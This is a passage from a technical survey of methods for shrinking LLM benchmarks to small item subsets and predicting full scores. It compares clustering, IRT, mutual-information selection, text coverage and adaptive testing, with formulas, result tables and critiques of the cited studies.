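Those are the weights that Anchor Points would use. Vivek and colleagues introduced this method in 2024. It describes each item by the results of the source models, the models whose past results guide the choice. It then uses k-means clustering to group items that the source models answered alike, with as many clusters as the evaluator wants items. From each cluster $k$ it keeps the most central item, and it weights that item by the cluster's share of the benchmark:

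$$\hat{s} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, x_k,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of items in the cluster and $x_k$ is the new model's result on the item that represents it. In the small table, two clusters would put the three train problems together and pair anatomy with contract law, because the four models have identical results on those two subjects.

tinyBenchmarks (Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) keeps about 100 items. It first fits an IRT model to the source models' results, then clusters items by their fitted parameters instead of by the raw results. It also uses the IRT model for estimation. The new model's answers give an estimate of its ability, and the IRT formula turns that into a chance of success on each item that the model did not answer. The most accurate version of the method, gp-IRT, combines this prediction with the cluster-weighted average:

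$$\hat{s} = \lambda\, \hat{s}_{\text{weighted}} + (1-\lambda)\, \hat{s}_{\text{IRT}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + \sigma^2/4n}.$$

Here $b$ is the estimated bias of the IRT prediction, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the item scores and $n$ is the number of items kept. With a bias of 2 points and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the weighted average gets 39% of the weight at 100 items and 86% at 1,000. The method therefore relies on the IRT model mainly when there are few real answers.

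metabench (Kipnis and colleagues, 2025) selects items from several benchmarks together. After fitting an IRT model, it divides the source models' range of ability into bins and keeps the item with the highest Fisher information in each bin. This gives the subset some items suited to weak models and some suited to strong ones. A generalised additive model, a form of regression that can fit curves, then predicts the full scores. metabench needs many source models for a good fit, and *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* found that it tended to do poorly with 50 or fewer.

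### Items that are informative without repeating each other

The same paper treats the whole procedure as a standard statistical problem, in which an analyst picks a few columns from a large table and uses them in a regression. To pick the items, it uses an established method called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), which relies on mutual information. The mutual information between two items is how much knowing a model's result on one reduces uncertainty about its result on the other. For items scored right or wrong, it is

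$$I(x_i,x_j) = \sum_{a,b \in \{0,1\}} p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of source models that score $a$ on item $i$ and $b$ on item $j$. An item's relevance is its mutual information with the source models' full scores, $\bar{s}$. Its redundancy is its average mutual information with the items already in the subset $C$. The method starts with the most relevant item and then keeps adding the item with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy:

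$$g(i) = \frac{I(x_i,\bar{s})}{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} I(x_i,x_j)}.$$

The original train problem from the small table shares one bit of information with the reworded version, 0.31 bits with the version with smaller numbers, and none with the anatomy or contract-law questions. If the subset already contains the original, the method would therefore add the anatomy or contract-law question next. It would then treat the other as a copy, because it compares items only by which models passed them.

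Choosing items by relevance alone produced worse predictions than mRMR, which also avoids redundancy. This is evidence that items with overlapping results waste space in a subset. But mRMR doesn't remove the effect of repeated questions on the ranking, because it measures relevance against the full benchmark score. If most of a benchmark tests one skill, items that test that skill will tend to look the most relevant.

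For estimation, the paper uses ridge regression. The basic version predicts the score as $w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i$ and penalises large weights, which is necessary because a subset often has more items than there are source models. The version that worked best on right-or-wrong items, kernel ridge regression with a quadratic kernel, also considers pairs of items. Passing two particular items can then raise the prediction by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. The prediction for a new model can be written as

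$$\hat{s} = \sum_k \alpha_k \left(x \cdot x_k + 1\right)^2,$$

where the sum runs over the source models, $x \cdot x_k$ counts the chosen items that both the new model and source model $k$ pass, and the weights $\alpha_k$ come from the fit. The prediction thus depends on how far the new model's right answers overlap with those of models whose full scores are known. That is a weakness when the new model is stronger than all of them, which the next section takes up.

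### Separating the two gains

The paper compared these methods on seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had results for 448 models. The table gives results for subsets of 10% of the items, with 30 source models drawn from across the score range. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is in percentage points and gives large errors the most weight. Kendall's τ compares the predicted ranking of the other models with their ranking on the full benchmark.

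| How the items were chosen | How the score was estimated | RMSE | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Plain average | 3.54 | 0.770 |
| At random | Average corrected with source models' results | 3.02 | 0.770 |
| Anchor Points | Cluster-weighted average | 4.88 | 0.744 |
| tinyBenchmarks | Weighted average and IRT (gp-IRT) | 2.35 | 0.796 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | Ridge regression | 2.48 | 0.776 |
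| Best of 10,000 random subsets | Kernel ridge regression | 2.31 | 0.800 |
| mRMR | Ridge regression | 2.22 | 0.823 |
| mRMR | Kernel ridge regression | 1.93 | 0.835 |

The combination of mRMR and kernel ridge regression did best on both measures. A plain average over random items would need about 27% of the benchmark to reach an RMSE of 1.93 points, according to the sampling formula in the previous section. Ranking improved less. The best method put 8.2% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 11.5% for a plain average over random items.

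Most of the improvement in score error seems to come from how scores are estimated. In the search baseline, the researchers drew 10,000 random subsets, fitted a regression to each using three quarters of the source models, and kept the subset with the lowest error on the rest. With 30 source models, that left only seven or eight for comparing the subsets, so the chosen one was probably not much better than an ordinary random subset. Yet kernel ridge regression on its items had an RMSE of 2.31 points, compared with 3.54 for a plain average over random items. Replacing the search with mRMR, while keeping the same form of regression, reduced the RMSE only to 1.93.

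Selection contributed more to the ranking, where the same two steps raised τ from 0.770 to 0.800 and then to 0.835. The method in the second row of the table shows that a better estimate of the score need not improve the ranking. It predicts the new model's results on the skipped items from the source models' results, then corrects for the average error on the items the new model answered. This reduced the RMSE by about half a point but left τ unchanged. One likely reason is that much of the error moves all the models' scores in the same direction, as with the random subsets in the previous section.

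Anchor Points did worse than random items with a plain average. The paper found that kernel ridge regression improved predictions from the subsets chosen by both Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks, so the Anchor Points items were not necessarily bad. On ARC-Challenge, the original Anchor Points estimates for the source models fell into two groups, depending on which models had been used to select the items. Clustering hundreds of items by the results of only 30 models probably leaves many cluster boundaries, and therefore many weights, to chance. Anchor Points looked better in the comparison by Yauney and colleagues, which used much smaller subsets and up to 300 source models.

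The advantage of mRMR also depends on the data. With only 15 source models, tinyBenchmarks had lower score errors than mRMR because there were too few results to tell which items were informative. On text summaries with continuous scores, mRMR was not consistently better than the random search. On four sets of programming tasks, the researchers chose items using the success rate on a single attempt, then predicted the chance of at least one success in up to 64 attempts. With 10% or 15% of the items, Anchor Points with ridge regression in place of its original weights gave the best results. mRMR's preference for medium difficulty may have helped less here because a task of medium difficulty for one attempt can be easy for 64.

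Where no published results are available, the evaluator must also test the source models on every item. Testing 30 source models takes 30 full evaluations, and a 10% subset saves nine tenths of an evaluation for each new model, so the evaluator would have to test 34 new models before saving anything overall. The subset could therefore save work for a developer who tests hundreds of training checkpoints, but not for someone choosing among five models.

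### Fisher information in DualEval

In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that 10% of items can reproduce a ranking with a Spearman's ρ of at least 0.95. They tested 18 leading models on 600 coding items, 400 maths items and 600 items on other subjects. About half of the items had answers that could be marked right or wrong. The rest were open-ended prompts, for which a separate model trained on human preferences scored the replies. The researchers fitted one IRT model to both kinds of data and ranked the models by ability.

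They then scored each item by its Fisher information. For items marked right or wrong, this was the first section's formula averaged over the 18 models. In all three subject areas, the ranking from the top 10% of items correlated with the full ranking at a ρ of at least 0.95, and the top 30% reached 0.99. Choosing items by discrimination alone worked almost as well, but choosing items whose difficulty was close to the models' median ability was less reliable.

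Li and colleagues used the same 18 models to select the subset and to test it, with none held out. They estimated each item's discrimination and difficulty from the models' results on all the items, and used those estimates to select the subset. They then re-estimated the models' abilities on the subset and compared the result with the original ranking. An item has high discrimination when its results closely follow the models' estimated abilities, so the procedure favours items that already agree with the ranking it is meant to recover.

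A subset chosen to match the scores of one group of models may not work for other models. Suppose 18 models answer 600 items by tossing a coin, so that their ranking is pure chance. Their scores on a random 60 items would have a correlation of about 0.32 with their full scores. If an evaluator instead picks the 60 items whose results correlate most closely with the full scores, the correlation rises to about 0.97. That subset would reproduce the ranking of the 18 models almost perfectly, but it would not help predict how a nineteenth model would do.

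DualEval's models range from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.5 and clearly differ in ability, so its result is not all chance. But the test does not measure how much of the agreement would remain for new models. A better test would estimate the item parameters from some of the models and rank the others, as the mRMR comparison did.

Li and colleagues' result mostly shows that many items carry little information about these 18 models, though they describe it as evidence of substantial redundancy. A subset chosen by Fisher information could easily contain both an item and its exact copy, since the two have the same Fisher information.

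### Covering the questions' text

For a new benchmark there may be no past results at all. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, chose items by their text, using an objective called facility location. The name comes from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. If $w_{ij}$ is the similarity between items $i$ and $j$, the objective for a subset $A$ of all the items $V$ is

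$$f(A) = \sum_{i \in V}\max_{j \in A} w_{ij}.$$

A subset's score is the sum, over all items in the full set, of each item's similarity to the closest item in the subset. A second copy of an item adds almost nothing, because the first is already about as similar to the other items. If the three train problems in the small table have similarities of 0.95 with one another and all other pairs have similarities of 0.2, a subset with one item per subject scores 4.9, while a subset with two train problems and the anatomy item scores 4.15.

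Finding the best subset is impractical for large benchmarks, so the researchers added items one at a time, each time choosing the one that raised the objective most. This method is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the objective's best possible value. They measured similarity using embeddings of each question together with material such as its answer or tests. They kept only each item's strongest similarities because otherwise a few items would cover nearly everything slightly, and later choices would hardly matter. They also set the similarity between items from different benchmarks to zero.

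They tested the method on 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks in coding, maths, knowledge, instruction following and tool use, using results from 18 models. They estimated a model's score on each benchmark as the plain average of its scores on the chosen items. The table compares facility location with random selection. The overall error is the average relative error in a model's score across the whole suite, and the error by skill is the average relative error when each of the five areas is scored separately.

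| Prompts kept | Overall error, random | Overall error, facility location | Error by skill, random | Error by skill, facility location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8.4% | 5.0% | 21.3% | 14.1% |
| 120 | 9.1% | 5.9% | 17.9% | 13.9% |
| 200 | 7.9% | 5.3% | 17.4% | 11.3% |

These are relative errors, so a 5% error on a score of 60% is 3 points. The errors for individual skills are larger than the error for the overall average because an overestimate in maths can cancel an underestimate in coding when the two are averaged. Eighty prompts is only about two per benchmark, far too few to estimate scores on individual benchmarks.

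Facility location had lower errors than random selection at every size in the table, and also when the researchers allowed similarities between benchmarks. However, its overall error did not fall between 80 and 200 prompts. One possible reason is that a plain average gives every chosen item equal weight. Facility location spreads its choices over different kinds of question, so a rare kind can make up a larger share of the subset than of the full benchmark. In the small table, it would choose one item per subject, and a plain average of those items would estimate the original scores poorly. Weighting each chosen item by the number of items it represents, as Anchor Points does, might bring the estimates closer to the full benchmark scores.

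Choosing the hardest items gave an overall error of about 68%, among the study's weakest results. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, but a plain average over very hard items will be far below the full score however diverse the items are. A regression on the same items might have recovered much of the full score, so the result is not a fair test of choosing by difficulty.

The study did not measure rank correlation, so it does not show whether these subsets keep models in the same order. The selection also relied partly on past results. In each round of testing, the researchers used the scores of 12 models to decide how many similarities to keep for each item, then measured the errors on the other six. This is far less information than a method such as tinyBenchmarks needs. Selecting items by their text may also be more dependable when few models are available. With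 80 prompts, facility location had an overall error of 5.0% when it used text and 14.1% when it used item descriptions learned from the models' results.

The same objective can also be used to select whole benchmarks or subjects. Yao and colleagues used correlations between the scores of several thousand models to choose a few of MMLU's 57 subjects, then predicted the scores on the rest. One well-chosen subject explained 86% of the variation in the others, and five explained 92%. Randomly chosen subjects did nearly as well, explaining 77% with one subject and 89% with five, because scores in most subjects rise and fall together.

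They also ordered the 35 benchmarks by how much each added to the text already covered. MMLU came first and MMLU-Pro 25th. The 2025 edition of AIME, a high-school maths competition, came eighth, and the 2024 edition came 34th. The order is a sensible guide to overlapping content, but it does not show which benchmarks rank models alike. For example, the two AIME editions contain different problems, and a model may have seen one set in training but not the other.

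### Independent sets on similarity graphs

In *Consistent and Distinctive*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) set out to remove similar questions with a graph. Each prompt is a node, and links are meant to join prompts with similar embeddings. An independent set is a group of nodes with no links between them, so the largest such set should be the largest subset without near-duplicates. If the three train problems in the small table were all linked to each other, the largest independent set would contain one of them, plus the anatomy and contract law questions.

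The published rule contradicts this aim. It links two prompts when the distance between their embeddings is at or above a threshold, so an independent set would contain only prompts that are close together. The paper describes the chosen prompts as diverse in some places and as similar to each other in another.

The subset sizes seem to fit the published rule better than the intended one. At the loosest setting, the graph links 5% of all pairs, or about 50 links per prompt in a benchmark of 1,000, yet the method keeps roughly 80% of the prompts. Links between distant prompts would easily explain this, because a few unusual prompts would have most of the links, and removing them would leave a large set of more typical ones. If so, the method would remove rare questions and keep redundant ones.

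The researchers tested 66 models on GPQA, IFEval and 1,000-question samples of MMLU-Pro and Omni-MATH. They used six embedding models and several ways of measuring distance and finding independent sets. The table gives average results for three thresholds. The last column shows what the previous section's formula gives for random subsets of the same average size, assuming that the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 15 points.

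| Share of prompts removed | Average prompts kept | ρ with the full ranking | Expected ρ for a random subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88–93% | 70 | 0.905 | about 0.93 |
| 62–70% | 245 | 0.974 | about 0.98 |
| 37–45% | 429 | 0.992 | about 0.99 |

The graph method therefore shows no clear advantage over random choice in preserving the ranking. This calculation is rough because the spread of model abilities differs between benchmarks. Across all settings, ρ averaged 0.92 on IFEval, where the models scored between 57% and 95%, and 0.99 on Omni-MATH, where they scored between 7% and 72%. Kjorvezir and colleagues attribute IFEval's lower average to embeddings predicting performance poorly on instruction-following tasks, but the narrower range of scores could explain much of it.

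They also argue that a low ρ can be a good sign, which is correct in principle if the full benchmark has too many questions of one kind. Their evidence that the subsets correct this bias is that repeated runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same ranking. But runs on the same graph are likely to choose many of the same prompts, and a method that always dropped the rare questions would be just as consistent. To show that the new ranking is better, they would need an outside measure, such as the models' results on a benchmark with a deliberately balanced mix of questions.

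### Choosing the next item during the test

The methods described so far fix the subset before testing begins. Fluid Benchmarking, which Hofmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead chooses items for each model during the test. It uses each item's difficulty and discrimination from an IRT model fitted to past results. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the new model's ability and selects the item with the most Fisher information at that level. A model that keeps answering correctly gets harder questions. In the first section's example, a well-matched item provides between five and six times as much information as one that is much too easy.

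The result is an ability estimate on the IRT scale, not a percentage of right answers, so two models can be compared even if they answered different questions, provided the item parameters are right for both. Ling and colleagues point out that adaptive testing takes longer, because each choice depends on earlier answers, and that evaluators need to keep a full record of the questions asked so others can reproduce the result. In their classification, Fluid Benchmarking selects the next item but not the stopping point, while Flash-HELM sets how many examples a model needs.

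Adaptive selection can still choose near-duplicate questions. Two versions of one problem usually have similar difficulty and discrimination, so if the first is the best item for testing a model, the second will often be among the best to ask next. Under the IRT model, the second answer would count as new evidence, although it adds little. An evaluator can prevent this by grouping near-duplicates beforehand and allowing only one item from each group.

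### How far the results can be compared

The table brings together the main results. Errors in points are average absolute errors, and ρ is the Spearman correlation with the full ranking.

| Method | Information needed to choose items | Items kept | Score error | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, plain average | None | 10% | 2.8 points | 0.89 |
| Anchor Points | Past results | 10% | 3.8 points | 0.87 |
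| tinyBenchmarks (gp-IRT) | Past results | 10% | 1.9 points | 0.92 |
| mRMR with kernel ridge regression | Past results | 10% | 1.5 points | 0.95 |
| metabench | Past results from many models | Set by evaluator | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| DualEval | Results of the ranked models | 10% | Not measured | At least 0.95 |
| Facility location | Text, plus some scores for tuning | 80 of 61,498 | 5.0% of the score | Not measured |
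| Similarity graphs | Text | 7–12% | Not measured | 0.91 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | Past results and the model's answers so far | Set by evaluator | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |

Only the first four rows can be compared directly, because they use the same benchmarks, source models and test models. DualEval's ρ looks as good as mRMR's, but it was measured on models whose results were used to choose the items. The similarity graph result comes from 66 models with widely spread scores, which makes a high ρ easier to reach. Facility location's error is relative and covers a whole suite, so it cannot be compared with an error in points on one benchmark. Ling and colleagues also found that differences in evaluation settings made the results across their survey hard to compare or combine.

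## Whether a subset still works on newer and stronger models

Selection methods that use past results rely on new models resembling the old ones. If every old model either passed both of two items or failed both, a clustering method can keep one item and count its result twice. The estimate of the full benchmark score then goes wrong if a new model passes one of the items and fails the other.

The anatomy and contract-law questions in the first section's table are such a pair. Anchor Points could keep only the anatomy question, with a weight of two fifths, and one train problem, with a weight of three fifths. Suppose two new models, E and F, both solve every version of the train problem. Of the other two questions, E passes only the law question and F passes only the anatomy question.

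| Model | Train problem (three versions) | Anatomy | Contract law | Full score | Estimate from the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Pass | Fail | Pass | 80% | 60% |
| F | Pass | Pass | Fail | 80% | 100% |

E and F tie on the full set but are 40 points apart on the subset.

Items that every source model failed cause a larger problem when the new model is stronger. Their results don't vary, so mRMR finds no information in them, and giving them weight doesn't improve a regression's fit. Suppose the source models all failed the same 40 items of a 100-item benchmark, and a new model passes 55 of the other 60 and 30 of those 40. A regression that predicted the source models' scores perfectly from the other 60 items would give the new model 55%, although its true score is 85%.

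### A test with stronger target models

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 benchmark prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and the image classification benchmark ImageNet. Each benchmark had results from between 83 and 448 models. Each method could use a target model's answers to only 50 items, plus the source models' answers to every item.

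The researchers ran two tests, each repeated 100 times. In the first, a random three quarters of the models served as source models and the rest as targets, so the two groups were similar. In the second, the source models were the weakest half and the targets were the strongest 30%. The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated score, in percentage points.

| Method | Similar targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
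|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items, ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Items and weights fitted by gradient descent | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Lasso (a regression that drops most items) | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Principal components used to fill in missing results | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
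| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| tinyBenchmarks, IRT prediction alone | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| tinyBenchmarks, gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random items, corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

With similar targets, a regression on random items did almost as well as the best method. Searching through 10,000 subsets reduced the average error by only 0.2 points, which supports the previous section's finding that most of the gain in score accuracy comes from estimation.

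With stronger targets, the same regression's error rose from 2.9 to 13.6 points, about three times the error of a plain average. The plain average does not use source models, so its error hardly changed. The two tinyBenchmarks methods stayed much more accurate than the regressions, perhaps because an IRT model links every item to ability. A model that passes nearly all the chosen items gets a high estimated ability, and therefore a high predicted chance of passing the rest. But neither method was more accurate than the plain average.

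Regression tends to pull unusual results towards the source models' average, which helps with similar models and hurts with stronger ones. In a simplified version that uses only the model's average on $n$ random items, the fitted slope is

$$\frac{V}{V + \sigma^2/n},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the source models' true scores and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one answer. If the source models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the slope with 50 items is two thirds. A model 30 points above the source average then gets an estimate about 10 points too low. With 200 items, the shortfall would be only 3.3 points, whereas the measured error fell only from 13.6 to 11.1. Most of the error therefore probably comes from relationships between items that held for the weak models but not for the strong ones.

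The second test is harsher than many real cases, since an evaluator would normally include the best existing models among the source models. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also measured errors in scores, not in rankings. A method that underestimates every strong model by 12 points could still rank those models correctly among themselves, but it would place them too low relative to the source models.

A model does not have to be stronger to cause trouble. The researchers also measured how similar each target's pattern of right and wrong answers was to each source model's:

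$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which the two models get the same result, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from their overall scores if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that each score 80% would match on 68% of items by chance, so if they match on 84%, their similarity is 0.5. After adjusting for scores near 0% or 100% being easier to estimate, the researchers found that estimates for less similar models tended to have larger errors under nearly every method except the plain average. For the regression on random items, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks.

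### A correction based on the new model's own answers

Only the corrected average, which adapts augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), beat the plain average on stronger models. The other regressions learn how a subset relates to the full score in the source models, then apply that rule to a new model. AIPW instead fits a separate regression for each new model, using the items that model has answered. The regression uses the source models' results on an item to predict whether the new model passes it.

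Let $\bar{s}_C$ be the new model's average on the $n$ chosen items. Let $\bar{p}_C$ be the average prediction for those items and $\bar{p}_{\text{rest}}$ the average prediction for the other $N-n$. The formula in Zhang, Dorner and Hardt simplifies to

$$\hat{s} = \bar{s}_C + \frac{N-n}{N}\left(\bar{p}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{p}_C\right).$$

For example, suppose a model passes 30 of 50 random items from a benchmark of 1,000. The regression's predictions average 60% on those items and 56% on the other 950, which suggests the sample was slightly easier than the rest. The estimate is then 60% − 0.95 × 4 points, or 56.2%. If the source models' results don't help predict the new model's, the two averages will be about the same and the estimate will stay close to the plain average.

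With 50 items, AIPW had a lower error than the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks when the target models were stronger, but the average reduction was only 12.6%, about the same as from testing 65 random items instead of 50. When the target models were similar, the reduction was 30.4%, equivalent to testing about 100 random items. The advantage shrinks as the subset grows, and with 200 items it was only 2.3% for stronger models.

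A larger random sample is therefore a strong alternative, especially for an evaluator who would have to run the source models first. In Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's results for stronger models, the error averaged 3.1 points for a plain average of 100 random items and 4.0 for AIPW with 50 items. For similar models, it averaged 3.3 points for the plain average with 100 items and 2.7 for the best method with 50. They conclude that a plain average with twice as many items beats every other method, even on similar models, but their results support this only for stronger models.

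### Unstable item estimates

Methods based on IRT have a further problem when there are few source models, because the estimates of each item's difficulty and discrimination are uncertain. Jiang and colleagues simulated 18,000 conditions, using three common IRT models and four ways of fitting them: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network. As the first section noted, the scalable methods can be unreliable when the set of source models is small or unevenly spread.

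The basic formula for the precision of an item's discrimination $a$ shows why. For an item of medium difficulty, and assuming that the models' abilities are already known, the standard error is about

$$\mathrm{SE}(a) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_m (\theta_m - b)^2 P_m(1-P_m)}},$$

where the sum runs over the source models. A model whose ability is close to the item's difficulty contributes almost nothing, because discrimination is a slope, and estimating a slope requires models on both sides. The table applies the formula to an item with a true discrimination of 1.

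| Source models | Standard error, abilities with a standard deviation of 1 | Standard error, abilities with a standard deviation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 400 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Choosing the items with the highest estimates makes the error worse. Suppose all 1,000 items in a benchmark have a true discrimination of 1, and an evaluator with 30 source models keeps the 100 that look most discriminating. The estimated discriminations of those 100 would average about 1.8, so the evaluator would overestimate their Fisher information by a factor of more than three. These errors can also change the ranking. In a two-parameter IRT model, estimated ability depends on the sum of $a_i x_i$ over the items, so two models with the same number of right answers can be ranked one above the other solely because of errors in $a$.

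If every model above a certain ability passes an item and every model below it fails, the item's estimated discrimination grows without limit, because a steeper curve always fits better. Such perfect splits are more likely with few models. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* reports that a standard IRT package can also break down when two items have nearly identical results, so near-duplicates can prevent an evaluator from fitting the IRT model. In the paper's simulations, adding items improved the ability estimates but did little for the item estimates, which improved with more models.

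### Agent benchmarks

AI agents work through long tasks with tools, so each task is expensive to run, and agent benchmarks usually have only a few hundred tasks. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) used published results to simulate stopping evaluations early and test how much of a benchmark is needed to decide whether one agent beats another. The results came from SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, which test software repair; AppWorld, where agents operate apps through code; and tau-bench, which simulates customer service.

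His main rule resamples the observed tasks and declares a result only if at most 5% of the resamples give the opposite result. It also requires tasks from every group, such as every code repository, roughly in proportion to the group's size. If either requirement isn't met, the comparison stays unresolved. A share of tasks counts as sufficient if wrong decisions in each direction and inadequate coverage each stay at or below 5%, and no more than 25% of comparisons are unresolved. The table gives the smallest sufficient share for each size of lead the evaluator might want to detect.

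| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of agents | Any lead | Lead above 5 points | Lead above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 153 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 278 | 6 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 276 | More than 95% | 55% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 500 | 78 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With a quarter of SWE-bench Verified, the rule met its targets for errors and coverage but left 94% of comparisons unresolved when the goal was to detect any lead. Unresolved comparisons were a bigger obstacle than wrong decisions, so reporting only the error rate would make that quarter look sufficient.

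The 90% figure is probably due more to the coverage rule than to closely matched agents. On Verified, 69% of agent pairs were more than 10 points apart, almost the same share as on AppWorld (71%), where 15% of the tasks were enough. A lead that large should usually be clear well before 450 tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, Huang found that 75% of the tasks were enough to detect any lead when each repository was allowed to fall one task short of its proportional share.

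The resampling rule also adds caution because it treats the observed tasks as a sample from an unlimited supply. Suppose one agent leads another by 6 tasks after 285 of 300, and the two get different results on a fifth of tasks. About a fifth of the resamples would put the other agent level or ahead, so the rule would leave the pair unresolved. But the two would be expected to differ on only about three of the 15 remaining tasks, so the leader is very unlikely to lose its lead.

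On tau-bench, running the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much as the full run, but those tasks never covered the three domains adequately. This subset missed four of the five cases in which one agent led another by more than 5 points on the full benchmark. The test included only four agents, but it shows how choosing tasks by cost can unintentionally select for a skill.

Huang also tried sampling more tasks from repositories where the two agents' results varied most. This lowered the share of tasks needed on SWE-bench Lite to 75% for any lead, 50% for a lead above 5 points and 25% for one above 10 points. However, he calculated the variation from completed results, which an evaluator would not have for a new agent. Estimating it from earlier agents would again assume that new agents resemble old ones. There may also be too few earlier agents for a good estimate, since the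 78 pairs on Verified came from only 13 systems.

### Recalibrating and keeping some random items

The most direct remedy is to run some new models on the full benchmark, add their results to the source data and choose the subset again. Ling and colleagues recommend testing compressed benchmarks on new releases and refreshing them when they no longer cover or separate models well. Results from a few new models can reveal items that no longer belong together, such as the anatomy and law questions, but they are not enough to re-estimate every item from scratch. If the new results replaced the old ones, the estimates would no longer be outdated but would be very noisy.

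An evaluator can notice sooner that a subset is failing if part of it is chosen at random. A new model's average score on the random items is an unbiased estimate of its full-benchmark score, however the model behaves, so a large difference between that average and the predicted score suggests that the prediction is biased. Checking a single model this way requires a fairly large number of random items. With 50 items and a score near 60%, the standard error is about 7 points, and an evaluator who looks for differences of two standard errors would detect a 12-point bias only about 40% of the time. With 200 items, the evaluator would detect it about 93% of the time. AIPW uses the random items more efficiently because it corrects the estimate as well as showing that it is biased.

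### Adding benchmarks without changing the scale

Recalibration can make old and new results hard to compare. Refitting an IRT model changes its ability scale, so a model's earlier ability estimate may no longer mean the same thing. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, borrow a solution from educational testing called fixed-parameter calibration. They first fit an IRT model to an initial benchmark and choose about 100 representative items, called anchors. When a new benchmark arrives, they estimate the parameters of its items while holding those of the old anchors fixed. They use a version of IRT with several abilities, in which the chance of passing item $i$ is

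$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i^{\top}\theta + d_i)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ lists the model's abilities, $a_i$ measures how strongly the item depends on each ability, and $d_i$ sets how easy the item is. A new model answers only the anchors, and the fitted formula predicts its accuracy on the complete benchmarks.

They tested this on six benchmarks with 395 models and on MMLU's 57 subjects with 428 models, adding the benchmarks or subjects one at a time in random order. With 100 anchors per benchmark, the average error was 2 to 3 points. Refitting all the parameters at each step did not improve accuracy. On the six benchmarks, the rank correlation with the full results was 0.94, compared with 0.91 for random items. On MMLU, random items did just as well with 25 or more per subject. Some MMLU subjects have only 100 questions, so a subset of 100 can contain an entire subject.

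Fixed-parameter calibration keeps scores comparable as benchmarks accumulate, but it does not account for new models behaving differently. If two anchors measured the same thing in old models but measure different things in new ones, holding their parameters fixed means scoring the new models with outdated estimates. An evaluator could periodically re-estimate each anchor's parameters on recent models and drop the anchors whose parameters have changed. That would take many models, since Habba and colleagues found that predictions on the six benchmarks were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable only at around 100.

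### Predicting from scattered answers

Complete results for 100 recent models may not exist. Every Eval Ever, a shared collection of evaluation results, covers 165 models and 36 benchmarks but has results for only 15% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses such incomplete records, even when models have answered different questions.

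They compare the text of the models' answers using embeddings. For models $i$ and $k$, the similarity is

$$A_{ik} = \frac{\sum_{j}\sum_{l} K_Q(u_j,u_l)\,K_R(x_{ij},x_{kl})}{\sum_{j}\sum_{l} K_Q(u_j,u_l)},$$

where $j$ runs over the questions that model $i$ answered and $l$ over those that model $k$ answered. $K_Q$ measures how similar two questions are and $K_R$ how similar two answers are, so answers to closely related questions count most. The method turns these similarities into a map of the models and predicts a new model's score from its five nearest neighbours. A final version blends this prediction with the model's average on the questions it has answered.

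The researchers tested it with 93 models on 18 tasks from HELM and with 45 models on 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever. The table gives the average error in points when each model answers one or eight questions per task.

| Method | HELM, 1 question | HELM, 8 questions | Every Eval Ever, 1 question | Every Eval Ever, 8 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 29.2 | 9.2 | 22.4 | 8.1 |
| IRT | 34.8 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
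| Nearest models | 13.7 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Blend | 12.6 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

IRT did badly here because the models did not share a set of questions that could place their abilities on one scale. The new method is most useful when there are almost no answers available. On HELM, a plain average over eight questions already beat the nearest-model prediction, though the blend was better than either.

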